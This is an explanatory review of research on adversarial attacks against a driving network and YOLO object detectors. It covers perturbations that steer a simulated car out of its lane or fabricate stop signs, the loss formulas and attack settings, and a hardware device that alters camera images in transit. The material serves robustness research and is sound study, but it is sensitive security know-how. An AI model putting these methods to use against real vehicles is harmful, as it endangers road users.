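# Adversarial attacks on autonomous driving and real-time object detection by Wenjie Ruan and co-authors

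## The two papers and the attacker they assume

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong output. When the input is an image, researchers call the change a perturbation, which is a small amount added to or subtracted from the pixel values. The first such attacks fooled networks that sort photographs into categories.

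At the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2023, Han Wu and four co-authors presented two papers that applied the idea to driving. One, which grew out of the preprint *Adversarial Driving* (Wu and Ruan, 2021), uses perturbations to steer a simulated car out of its lane. The other, *Adversarial Detection* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2022), attacks an object detector (a network that draws labelled boxes around the objects it finds in an image), making it report stop signs and other objects that are not there. Both attacks work on live images while the system runs, and they assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and can alter the camera's images before they reach the network.

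### Who did the work

Wu is the first author of both papers. The driving attack first appeared in March 2021 as a three-page preprint with two figures, written by Wu and Wenjie Ruan alone. They called it a demo meant to raise concern about using such driving networks where safety is at stake. Wu had posted seven revisions by December 2023. The conference version has five authors, listed as Wu, Syed Yunas, Sareh Rowlands, Ruan and Johan Wahlström. The dblp computer science bibliography lists the detection paper under the same five names from its first preprint in 2022. Yunas was at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and the others were at the University of Exeter. Ruan is the fourth author on both papers, so the attacks are at least as much Wu's work as his.

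Both conference papers also became part of Wu's Exeter thesis of October 2024, *Practical Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Models*, in which Wu (2024) asked, "Can we develop practical adversarial attacks against deep learning applications?" The papers supply much of the answer. The thesis adds a hardware attack that applies one precomputed perturbation to the images from a USB camera. Wu reported that it produced more stable false boxes than earlier work had, and that it significantly reduced the accuracy of software that tracks objects from frame to frame. The last part covers machine-learning services in the cloud, where the attacker does not have the weights. Wu criticised earlier researchers for adding their perturbations before the image was encoded and preprocessed, which Wu thought had given them an unfair advantage. The point at which the attacker can alter the image also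 matters a good deal for the driving work.

### Why a verification researcher builds attacks

Much of Ruan's research is on verification rather than attack. Verification means proving mathematically that a network keeps some property for every input in a given set, and he has published on it since 2018. In one of the first of these papers, he, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska analysed which outputs a network can reach and gave provable guarantees for the answer.

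In the textbook *Machine learning safety*, Huang, Jin and Ruan (2023) combine attacks, which find a trained model's weaknesses, with verification, which determines whether the model is free of them, and adversarial training, which reduces them. Adversarial training itself needs a good attack to generate its training images. The developer perturbs images to raise the network's error as far as a fixed limit on the perturbation allows, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on those images, and repeats.

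Another, more practical reason to study attacks is that large networks are hard to verify. A successful attack shows that a network fails on a given input, but a failed attack shows very little, since a better attacker might have succeeded. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, including Ruan, 2018) therefore held that attack techniques cannot directly certify a network. Proofs could, but the survey found that verification methods either coped only with small networks or gave approximate answers. That left attacks and ordinary testing as the realistic ways to examine a network large enough to steer a car. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning*, a conference tutorial by Ruan, Yi and Huang (2021), also presented attacks as a way to evaluate a model before trying to make it robust. The grant that funded Ruan's part in the tutorial,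 for accountable and explainable autonomous robots, also funded the two attack papers.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Ruan as a co-author, distinguishes adversarial robustness from probabilistic robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, whether any harmful perturbation exists within the allowed size. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the output stays correct when the perturbation is random, and *PRBench* calls it "arguably more relevant to real-world applications". Wu's two papers are about the worst case. They show what a perturbation computed for an attack can do, but not how often dirt, rain or sensor noise would produce the same effect.

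The two kinds of robustness are related, though. Across 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved both, and in most cases did better than methods designed for random perturbations. The models lost some accuracy on clean images. All of them were image classifiers, so further tests are needed to establish whether the result holds for driving networks.

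Ruan was a senior lecturer at Exeter and director of its Trustworthy AI Lab, according to the publisher's notes to *Machine Learning Safety*. By November 2025 he had moved to the Department of Computer Science at the University of Liverpool.

### How a gradient shows which pixels to change

A network receives a colour image as a long list of numbers. The detector in the second paper takes images of 416 by 416 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 519,000 numbers. On the usual scale, each number is between 0 and 255. The network computes its output by multiplying and adding these numbers through many layers, using constants fixed during training (the weights). In the simplest case, a driving network outputs a single steering value between -1 (full left) and 1 (full right).

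Suppose someone raises one pixel value by a tiny amount and leaves the rest alone. The steering value rises slightly, falls slightly, or barely changes. If the pixel change is small enough, the change in the steering value divided by the change in the pixel value is the derivative of the steering value with respect to that pixel value. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each pixel value in the image.

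A computer that has the weights can work backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus and obtain the whole list in one pass, without nudging half a million values in turn. Developers do nearly the same thing when they train a network, but they compute how the error changes with the weights and adjust those, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

A crude use of the gradient already goes a long way. Where a derivative is positive, a higher pixel value pushes the output up; where it is negative, a lower one does. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, keeps only this information about direction and throws away the sizes:

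η = ε · sign(∇J)

Here η is the perturbation, J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the image. The attack strength ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The sign function turns positive numbers into +1 and negative numbers into -1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises J. Pixel values with a derivative of zero don't change. Against a classifier, J is normally the error relative to the correct label. An attacker can push a car to the right by using the steering value as J, or to the left by using its negative.

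A made-up example shows why changes this small can matter. Suppose an image has 500,000 pixel values, and the steering value's derivative with respect to each is one millionth in size, positive for some and negative for others. Changing one pixel value by 1 has no noticeable effect. But the sign method chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, and with ε = 1 they shift the steering value by 0.5, a quarter of its whole range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by about 0.0007. Random noise is therefore a sensible comparison for the attack, because it changes the pixels by the same amount without aligning the effects.

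The sum is exact only if the output is a linear function of the pixels. In that case, no other perturbation within the same limit could do better. Real networks are nonlinear, so the sum becomes less accurate as ε grows. Many attacks therefore take several small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. The detection attack does this, and clips the perturbation to the allowed size after every step.

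### What the attacker knows and can change

Both papers describe white-box attacks, which require the attacker to know the network's structure and weights, as opposed to black-box attacks, which do not. Researchers easily meet this requirement because they have trained or downloaded the network themselves. An outsider attacking a manufacturer's own model would first have to get a copy, or build a substitute and hope that the perturbation also works on the original.

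The attacker must also be able to change the digital image after the camera takes it and before the network receives it. As evidence that this can happen, Wu and colleagues cite earlier security tests in which researchers altered camera images in transit inside the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. The detection attack applies its perturbation at the detector's own input size of 416 by 416 pixels, so the perturbation does not have to survive resizing or compression on the way. This access makes the attack easier, and Wu later criticized studies of cloud services for a similar convenience.

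Physical attacks avoid the break-in but have their own limits. A printed patch on a sign or a poster fools a detector only from certain distances and angles, and the attacker cannot change it without printing another. A translucent film on the camera lens requires access to the camera and a manufacturing process precise enough to reproduce the perturbation. The attacker can change a digital perturbation with every frame and place it anywhere. But Wu and colleagues concede that an attacker may not always have access to the input image, and neither paper establishes how hard it would be to get that access in a production car.

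### What the attacker wants

In the driving paper, the attacker chooses a direction, left or right. The target is an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Wu identifies it in the thesis as NVIDIA's model, which takes images from a front camera and returns a steering angle. In such a design, no later stage checks the network's output, so any error in it becomes a steering error.

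In the detection paper, the attacker chooses a region of the image and, in two of the three versions of the attack, the kind of object that should appear there. A detector of this type normally serves a modular driving system, which has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. A fabricated stop sign is an error in perception, and the car brakes only if the later parts act on it. A planner might ignore a box that lasts for a single frame or that another sensor contradicts. Wu and colleagues attacked the detector alone and left the effect on a modular system to future work.

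This makes the two results hard to compare. The steering attack has the more direct effect, but it was aimed at the less common design. *Adversarial Driving* stated in 2023 that most real vehicles were modular, though this may have changed. The detection attack is aimed at a component that modular vehicles do use, but it shows less about how the vehicle would move.

### Attacking a system while it runs

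Much of the earlier work studied offline attacks, in which researchers perturbed stored photographs or recorded video and could take as long as they liked over each image. An online attack has to keep up with a running camera. At 24 frames a second, the attacker has about 42 milliseconds for each frame, and a perturbation that arrives late was computed for a scene that has since changed. Attackers can meet this deadline in two ways, and Wu's driving paper tries both. An image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for every frame, so it needs a fast gradient calculation. An image-agnostic attack does the heavy computation beforehand and adds the same perturbation to every frame, which takes almost no computation while the camera is running but makes the attack somewhat less effective.

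A live attack also has no correct answers to be scored against, because no one can label a video stream as it arrives. With stored images, people have marked the correct boxes in advance or recorded how a human driver steered, and a researcher can count the network's mistakes against that record. Mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, depends on such labels. Ruan and co-authors instead use the network's own output on the unperturbed image as the reference. For steering, they measure how far the perturbation moves the output from that reference, and average the size of these movements to get the mean absolute deviation. For the detector, they count the boxes added to those it drew on the clean image.

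The substitution affects the attack as well as the scoring. For this kind of problem, J is often the squared distance between the output and the correct answer. If the network's own output stands in for the correct answer, that distance and its gradient both start at zero, so the sign method produces no perturbation. An attacker who aims for a particular direction, or for a box in a certain place, avoids this difficulty.

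The unattacked output is a reasonable baseline when the network already drives well, but comparing against it measures change, which is not always error. If the unattacked network is drifting left, a perturbation that steers it back to the right counts as a successful attack even though it improves the driving. The average also ignores where the car is, so a deviation of 0.1 scores the same on an empty straight as it does halfway round a sharp bend.

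## Steering a simulated car off the road

The network that Wu attacked learned to steer by copying human drivers. NVIDIA built the original for a test car, and Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe its training in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They recorded about 72 hours of driving, kept the parts where the driver stayed in lane, and trained the network to match the driver's steering for each camera image. The network is small, with nine layers and about 250,000 weights.

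Recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car returning to the middle of its lane, so they are poor training data on their own. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images shifted and rotated to look as though the car had strayed, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. An attack on a network trained this way has to overcome its corrections.

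Wu and Ruan retrained NVIDIA's design on new recordings of human driving. About 8,000 images came from a driving simulator, 12,000 from Gazebo (a simulator for robots) and 12,000 from a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. They published numerical results only for the driving simulator. The code released with *Attacking End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 conference paper by Wu, Yunas and colleagues, uses a simulator that Udacity, an online school, made for its self-driving car course.

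The simulator sends each camera frame to a server, which adds the perturbation, runs the network and returns a steering value. The car moves accordingly, and the next frame shows the road from its new position. Wu and Ruan wanted this kind of closed-loop test because a driving network might correct for an attack as a human driver would, which cannot be tested on stored images. They also reasoned that an attack that rarely succeeds on stored images could still cause an accident if it succeeded at a critical moment.

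### Two ways to compute the perturbation

The image-specific attack is the fast gradient sign method. Its objective J is the steering value y to push the car right and -y to push it left. The attack computes one gradient per frame, and the left perturbation is the negative of the right one.

To prepare the image-agnostic attack, the computer goes through a driving record frame by frame, adding the shared perturbation built up so far to each frame. If the network still steers the wrong way, the computer finds the smallest extra change that would flip the sign of the steering value, adds that to the shared perturbation, and clips the result to the allowed size. In a linear model, the smallest change that brings y to zero is

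Δη = -y · ∇y / ‖∇y‖²

where ‖∇y‖ is the length of the gradient, and a slightly larger change flips the sign.

This step comes from DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers that finds the shortest way across the boundary between two categories. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) left DeepFool out of their tests in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* because a steering network has no such boundary. Wu and Ruan created one by treating left and right as the two categories, with straight ahead as the boundary. The adaptation is clever but somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny change on a straight road crosses the boundary without doing much harm, and a car on a sharp bend can leave its lane without the steering switching between left and right.

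### What the tables show

The conference version averages its results over 800 attacks. The preprint used 1,000 attacks and a different limit on the image-agnostic perturbation, so the two versions' figures for the image-agnostic attack are only loosely comparable. All values below are mean absolute deviations.

| Perturbation | Preprint, 2021 | Conference version, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0.002 |
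| Image-agnostic | 0.10 left, 0.11 right | 0.111 |
| Image-specific | 0.51 left, 0.52 right | 0.478 |

At ε = 1, the image-specific attack moves the steering by almost a quarter of its full range. The image-agnostic attack moves it less than a quarter as far, but still about 55 times as far as noise does. The preprint also gave relative deviations of 952% for the left attack and 2,405% for the right, although the absolute deviations were nearly equal. The relative figures are much less useful because steering values on a straight road are close to zero, and dividing by them produces huge percentages.

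The image-agnostic attack stops improving above ε = 2 because its algorithm looks only for the smallest change that flips the sign of the steering value. Once most frames steer the wrong way, it adds little more to the perturbation, even when the limit allows it. The image-specific attack doesn't level off in this way, because it always changes every pixel value by the full ε. *Off the Rails* (2026), a later paper that attacks newer driving planners, trains a shared perturbation differently, by minimising an average loss over many scenes. An attacker who did this with the steering value itself would have a reason to keep changing that value after its sign had flipped.

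The reported speeds are 20 to 30 frames a second on a laptop's CPU and 600 to 700 on a graphics processor (GPU). Both are fast enough for the simulator, but 20 frames a second is too slow for a camera that records 24, and NVIDIA's test car ran at 30. An attacker would probably want a GPU for the image-specific attack, and using the car's own GPU could reveal the attack. A similar attack by Deng and colleagues, with five gradient steps per image, added about 60 milliseconds to each prediction by their version of NVIDIA's network and raised GPU memory use by about 12%. Their precomputed perturbations added almost no delay.

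### Why the attack beats noise by so much

Much of the gap between 0.478 and 0.002 follows from the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the more pixel values an attacker can change, the larger the combined effect, even though no single change gets bigger.

A linear model shows how large the gap could be. (This is the writer's own calculation and does not come from Wu's paper.) Let gᵢ be the derivative of the steering value with respect to pixel value i. The sign method shifts the steering by

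ε · Σ|gᵢ|

Noise that moves each pixel value up or down by ε at random shifts it, on average, by about

ε · √(2/π) · √(Σgᵢ²)

The ratio between the two reaches its maximum of √(πn/2), for n pixel values, when all the derivatives have the same size. The simulator's images are 160 by 320 pixels with three colours, so n is 153,600 and the attack can have at most about 490 times the effect of noise.

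The published figures for ε = 1 give a ratio of about 240 (190 to 320, allowing for rounding of the 0.002), which is well below the limit. The linear model would give this ratio if about 36,000 pixel values, roughly a quarter of the total, had equal influence on the steering and the rest had none. This seems plausible, since much of a camera image is sky and scenery.

At ε = 0.1, however, the rounded figures give a ratio above 490, which exceeds the linear model's limit. Rounding and the type of noise may partly explain this. If the noise took any value between -ε and ε instead of always being the full ε in size, the limit would rise to about 850. But the network is also not linear. Wu and Ruan's comparison suggests that the image-specific attack at ε = 0.1 is about as strong as the image-agnostic one at ε = 1. If so, making the image-specific attack ten times larger increases its effect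 only about fourfold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that image classifiers are less linear in the direction of a sign-method perturbation than in a random direction. The linear model therefore explains why the gap is large but only roughly predicts its size.

An ε of 0.1 also has a practical problem. Digital images often store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, any change smaller than one step is lost. An attacker could apply a change of 0.1 only after the car's software had converted the image to decimals, just before the network received it. A perturbation with ε = 1 would survive storage as an ordinary image.

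### How large a deviation matters

Wu and Ruan counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering further than random noise did, which is a low bar when noise moves it by 0.002. Deng and colleagues required a deviation of more than 0.3 on each frame, on a scale that also ran from -1 to 1. They chose 0.3 partly because a deviation that large made the path they drew on the road image clearly turn the wrong way. The image-specific average of 0.478 is above this threshold, while the image-agnostic average of 0.111 is well below it. The comparison is approximate because the two scales may not correspond to the same wheel angles.

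On recordings of real roads, the steering of Deng and colleagues' version of NVIDIA's network typically differed from the human driver's by about 0.106 (the root mean square error). The image-agnostic attack therefore moves the steering by about as much as such a network's ordinary error. But the attack is likely to be worse for the driving, because it keeps pushing in one direction, whereas ordinary errors go both ways.

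Deng and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of the two kinds of attack. Against their version of NVIDIA's network, an image-specific attack with repeated sign-gradient steps passed the 0.3 threshold on only 31.8% of frames, while a shared perturbation passed it on 99.9%. The shared perturbation distorted the images more than their other attacks did, and they optimised it to produce a set deviation, not just a change of sign. Their network had 6.3 million weights, about 25 times as many as NVIDIA's original. Wu's image-agnostic attack was therefore probably weak because of how it was computed and how small it had to be, and a better shared perturbation could be more dangerous.

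Deng and colleagues' results are more reassuring about attackers who don't have the weights. Perturbations computed on one network and applied to another had an average success rate of about 4%. The highest rate was 30%, for a shared perturbation computed on a much larger network and applied to NVIDIA's.

One defence, retraining NVIDIA's network on examples from the sign-gradient attack, cut that attack's success rate from 31.8% to 12%, but the shared perturbation still succeeded on every frame. Another defence compares the network's output on the original image with its output on a simplified copy, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. At its best setting, it caught 78% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones, which is more than one false alarm a second for a camera running at 24 frames a second.

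### Whether the car leaves the road

According to Wu and Ruan, the image-specific attack takes the car out of its lane "in several seconds". In the conclusion of the later version, they attribute this to the image-agnostic attack, apparently by mistake. A demonstration video shows the car leaving its lane, but they gave no crash rate, average time to leave the lane or results from repeated runs. These can't be worked out from the tables, which do not record where the car went.

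A constant steering perturbation does not necessarily take a car off the road. If a perturbation subtracts 0.1 from every steering value, the car drifts left, and a network that has learned to recover steers further right. Once that correction reaches 0.1, the drift stops, and the car may continue off-centre but within its lane. On a sharp right-hand bend, the same perturbation could leave the car turning too little to stay on the road. This fits Wu and Ruan's observation that the image-agnostic attack made the car hard to control at sharp corners. A perturbation of 0.478 needs a much larger correction, which may come too late or not at all.

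They called the image-agnostic attack stealthy, partly because it changes the steering so little. They also described the perturbations as too small to see, but didn't test this on people. The claim is very likely true at ε = 1, where no pixel value changes by more than one step out of 255, but it is less certain at higher strengths. Whether people could see the perturbations may not matter much, because nobody normally watches the images that pass between a car's camera and its steering network.

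Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, had already measured how an attack affected the car's driving. They painted black lines on the road in CARLA, another driving simulator, and had an end-to-end driving model drive over them. Their attacker didn't need gradients or access to the camera's images. An optimiser chose the position and angle of the lines, ran the simulation, and used the result to choose the next pattern.

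They ran 600 simulations for each type of road, using their best method of scoring patterns. On right turns, the car entered the opposite lane every time and crashed in 95.2% of runs. On left turns, it entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs but never crashed. A straight road was the hardest to attack, but the car still entered the opposite lane in 77.3% of runs and crashed in 7.5%. These figures come from patterns that an optimiser was making more disruptive, so they do not show how dangerous an ordinary skid mark would be.

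Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different route at a junction without committing any driving offence, which was harder. They had the most success making it go straight on instead of turning right, which worked in 25.9% of attempts, but they never made a car turn left when it should have gone straight. To find out why the lines worked, they traced the network's strongest responses back to the image. In one right turn, the lines changed the steering from 0.58 to -0.18, apparently because the network responded to them as it would to a kerb.

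Boloor and colleagues' work gives some support to Wu's choice of measure, mean absolute deviation. They first scored patterns by adding up the steering values over a run, but on straight roads and left turns this barely distinguished successful attacks from failures. On the straight road, the car swerved and then steered back, so the values partly cancelled out. The absolute difference in steering between an attacked run and a clean run worked best. Wu's measure is similar, although it compares two outputs for the same frame rather than two separate drives.

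Attacks on newer networks have had mixed results. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024; posted as a preprint in April 2026) computes shared perturbations that change steering and speed together. It cites Wu's conference paper for its mean-error measure but keeps the sign, so a shift in the wrong direction counts against the attack. At ε = 2, the attack shifted steering by an average of 29.2° on one network and 25.6° on another, both tested on simulated driving. A third network, which also uses motion between frames, shifted by only 3.54° on real video, even at ε = 5.

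This result does not show that motion information protects a car. The third network differed from the others in its design and test videos, and Zhang, Keung and colleagues altered its camera images but not its motion input. In a car that calculates motion from the same camera, an attacker who altered the images might corrupt both inputs.

In these tests, the one-step sign method shifted the steering by only about 1° on all three networks. Zhang, Keung and colleagues used it to attack steering and speed at once, and it changed the speed by 10.8 and 7.4 km/h on the two simulated networks. The single step may have mostly affected speed. Wu's attack targeted steering alone, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that one gradient step may be enough for NVIDIA's simple network and not for a more complex one.

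The larger shifts also need careful interpretation, because Zhang, Keung and colleagues computed each perturbation for a particular video of 15 to 66 frames and measured its effect on that same video. A live attacker would need a perturbation that also worked on road the car had not yet reached. The videos were also recorded in advance, so steering errors did not change the frames that followed. *AD²* (2026) avoids this limitation by testing newer driving systems in closed loop.

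## Making a detector report objects that are not there

The second paper turns from steering to the object detector of a modular driving system. It targets YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, two versions of a detector whose name stands for "You Only Look Once". Both find and label all the objects in an image in one pass, which makes them fast enough for robots and also lets an attacker compute a gradient from any of the detector's outputs back to the pixels.

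### How YOLO decides that something is there

YOLO lays three grids over a 416 by 416 image, with 13, 26 and 52 cells a side. The coarsest cells are 32 pixels wide and serve for large objects, and the finest are 8 pixels wide and serve for small ones. Every cell proposes three boxes of different shapes, so each image produces

3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647

candidate boxes, even if it shows a blank wall. In the standard version that Redmon and Farhadi (2018) describe in *YOLOv3*, a candidate consists of 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the confidence that it contains an object of any kind, and 80 give the probabilities of the classes the detector knows, such as car, person or stop sign.

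Two filters then remove nearly all the candidates. The first scores each candidate by multiplying its confidence by the probability of its most likely class, and drops any that score below a threshold. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, set this threshold at 0.1 for the older YOLOv2, so a candidate with a confidence of 0.2 needed a class probability of at least 0.5. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, discards other boxes of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*).

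An attacker can fabricate an object just by raising the score of a candidate that the detector has already produced. YOLOv3 makes this a little easier because it estimates each class probability separately, so the attacker can raise the probability of a stop sign without having to lower the other class probabilities.

### Keeping the perturbation inside a region

Wu and colleagues distinguish three ways of applying a perturbation δ to an image x. A mask m is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

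- Filter: x + δ
- Patch: (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ
- Overlay: x + m ⊙ δ

A filter changes the whole image slightly, as the steering attack does. A patch replaces part of the image, so the attacker can choose where it goes, but anyone looking at the image can see it. Wu introduced the adversarial overlay, which faintly changes one part of the image without replacing it. The attacker draws the region on a web page, and a server computes the overlay and adds it to the camera images.

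An attacker who works in a small region has fewer pixel values to change, and so has to change each one more. A region of 64 by 64 pixels covers 2.4% of the image and contains 12,288 values, compared with 153,600 in each image used for the steering attack. This difference is probably the main reason the detection attack needs an ε of about 8, while an ε of 1 was enough for the steering attack.

### Three losses

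Let cᵢ be the detector's raw confidence output for candidate i, and pᵢₜ its raw output for class t. The sigmoid function σ turns each into a number between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to increase one of three quantities:

- One target: the largest value of σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢₜ) among all candidates
- Many targets: Σᵢ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢₜ)
- Any class: Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢⱼ), where j runs over all the classes

The one-target version raises the score of a single candidate, the many-target version raises the chosen class's score for every candidate, and the any-class version raises every class's score for every candidate. All three take repeated sign-gradient steps of size α within the limit ε.

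Differentiating the product shows which candidates matter most. Writing C for σ(cᵢ) and P for σ(pᵢₜ), the gradient is

∇(C · P) = C · P · [(1 − C) ∇cᵢ + (1 − P) ∇pᵢₜ]

The factor C · P is tiny for a candidate the detector has firmly rejected, and the two factors in the bracket are tiny for an object it has firmly recognised. The summed losses therefore act most strongly on candidates between these extremes, which are also the easiest to raise above the threshold.

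As written, the one-target loss has no term to exclude real objects. If the scene already contains a real stop sign, that sign will usually have the highest score, so the attack will reinforce it instead of creating a new one.

The losses also have no term for the position of the new box. The mask controls position only indirectly, because changed pixels mostly affect nearby candidates. Wu and colleagues showed pictures with fabricated signs inside the chosen regions but did not measure how often a box landed where the attacker wanted it.

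### What the tests measured

The main tests used the 5,823 validation images of VOC 2012, a standard collection of everyday photographs. An attack counted as successful if it added at least one box within a set number of iterations. With ε = 8, α = 2 and a 64 by 64 region, the attack succeeded on about 90% of images within 20 to 30 iterations.

Strengths of 2 and 4 did much worse, even after 100 iterations. Raising ε from 8 to 10 added more boxes but barely changed the success rate. Steps larger than 4 made the attack less reliable, presumably because they overshot. The attack worked poorly with a region of 32 by 32 pixels and failed with regions smaller than 16 by 16.

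The shape of the region made no clear difference. A 1:3 rectangle produced slightly more boxes than a 1:1.5 rectangle, but it was also about 1% larger because of rounding, and Wu and colleagues drew no conclusion from this.

They also tried grey overlays, which change red, green and blue by the same amount and are less noticeable. Averaging the gradients from the three colour channels worked best, followed by using the green channel's gradient alone.

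The abstract gives the 90% figure for all three attacks, but the success curves cover only the any-class attack, where a false chair counts as much as a false stop sign. The paper gives no separate success rate for fabricating a chosen object. Wu and colleagues trained detectors on traffic signs for their robot demonstrations, but used detectors trained on the usual 80 classes for the photograph tests.

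The overlay formula adds the perturbation to the clean image once, but the printed pseudocode adds it again on every pass to an image that already contains it. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value could have moved by up to 36 by the seventh pass. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the images changed by more than the stated limit, and the overlays were easier to see than ε = 8 suggests.

### Counting boxes instead of mistakes

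Mean average precision combines how many of the labelled objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. Wu and colleagues rejected it because live video has no labels and because the metric measures damage to the detection of real objects, while their attack is meant to add false ones.

An earlier experiment supports the second argument. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked a YOLOv3 detector with a mean average precision of 83.43%. An attack that made objects vanish reduced this to 0.31%, and one that fabricated objects reduced it to 1.41%. The two scores are almost the same, although a car would presumably respond very differently to a road that appears empty and one that appears full of objects.

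In a companion paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), Chow's group had already defined measures other than mean average precision, with a separate success rate for each kind of targeted attack. For vanishing objects, they compared the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, so that measure needed no human labels.

Wu's count has its own weakness, because it ignores the label on each new box and how long the box lasts. A false stop sign that stays in place for two seconds is more serious than twenty boxes that flicker around the image, but the flickering boxes would score higher.

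### How real is "real time"?

One iteration takes 41 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a powerful desktop graphics card, which gives the reported speed of 24 frames a second. But one iteration is rarely enough to fabricate an object, as the averages for still images show.

| Boxes fabricated | 64 × 64 region | 128 × 128 region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.47 iterations, 306 ms | 4.40 iterations, 180 ms |
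| 3 | 12.03 iterations, 493 ms | 7.64 iterations, 313 ms |
| 5 | 13.62 iterations, 558 ms | 10.20 iterations, 418 ms |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 4.3 metres in 306 milliseconds, and a camera recording 24 frames a second captures seven more in that time. About one in ten images took much longer than average and still had no false box after 20 to 30 iterations, or roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, by which time the car would have travelled 11 to 17 metres.

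A larger region needs fewer iterations, and each iteration takes the same time whatever the region's size, because the computer calculates the gradient for the whole image. An attacker willing to change more of the image can therefore work faster.

For live video, Wu and colleagues' attack starts each frame with the overlay from the previous one and improves it a little, because consecutive frames look alike. If this works well, the 306 milliseconds are mostly a delay at the start, after which the false object stays in view while the attack keeps adjusting the overlay. The idea is reasonable, since a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only about 58 centimetres between frames at 24 frames a second.

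The evidence for it is a demonstration video, in which the attack ran at close to real-time speed on a laptop processor. Wu and colleagues tested the system with a computer's camera, a simulated robot and a real Turtlebot, but published no success rate for any of them. The averages in the table come from a test on still images, which Wu and colleagues call an offline attack. It is therefore unclear how often a fabricated object would persist from frame to frame, especially on a fast road or in a turn, where the view changes more quickly.

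### Was it the first?

Wu and colleagues call theirs the first real-time online attack on object detectors. Other researchers had already done most of the separate parts.

Before 2022, Eykholt and colleagues had already printed stickers that made YOLOv2 report stop signs on an office wall and a cupboard. The detector reported these signs in 25% to 79% of frames across several videos. The stickers were plainly visible, the camera was within about three metres, and the success rate depended heavily on the sticker's size and surroundings. But the attack needed no access to the digital image, and Eykholt and colleagues measured its success on video, which Wu's paper did not do.

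In *Daedalus*, Wang and colleagues shrank the detector's candidate boxes so that they overlapped less and passed through the duplicate filter. False boxes made up 99.9% of the resulting detections, and the attack also worked from a printed poster.

*TOG* is the closest predecessor. Its fabrication attack also used sign-gradient steps on YOLOv3, with a limit of 0.031 and a step of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are about 8 and 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, the same settings Wu later chose. The attack pushed the detector's output away from its normal detections, which produced many false objects, but the attacker could not choose where they appeared. Wu's paper describes *TOG* only as a patch that causes mislabelling and does not mention its fabrication attack.

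The speed was not much of an advance either. Chow and colleagues reported 0.37 seconds per image for a vanishing attack of up to ten iterations, on a similar graphics card and a YOLOv3 detector with a different internal network. They also spent eight hours computing a universal perturbation that took 0.00136 seconds to apply to an image. That is easily fast enough for live video, although they tested it on stored images and designed it to make objects vanish. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) had already reported computing perturbations 1,000 times faster than existing methods, and had applied them to video.

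Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, fixed screens to a car and changed the patches displayed on them while the system ran, so that a detector would fail to recognise the car.

The claim holds only in a narrow sense. Wu and colleagues seem to have been the first to compute a faint perturbation continuously from a live camera stream and use it to add objects in a region the attacker draws. Their main contribution is a working system built on an existing kind of attack. Detectors other than YOLO also have the weakness they exploited. Zhou (2025), in *NumbOD*, reported strong results against nine detectors with another digital perturbation.

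### Between the camera and the computer

All of these attacks assume the attacker can reach the digital image. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) acknowledges that digital perturbations are difficult to use against a real self-driving car because they require access to the detection system. Ruan did not co-write this follow-up, whose final version appeared in 2024.

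Their answer was the hardware attack that later became part of Wu's thesis. It alters the image on its way from the camera to the computer. The attack is named after the man-in-the-middle attack in network security, in which someone secretly changes messages between two parties. A device on the camera's connection adds the perturbation to every frame, so the attacker does not have to break into the computer.

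The attacker needs the detector's weights to compute the perturbation, and someone needs access to the camera or its connection, so Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the approach needs no assumption about access to the detection system. They suggest that a dishonest camera manufacturer could provide the camera access, which would make the attack as much a supply chain security problem as a software one.

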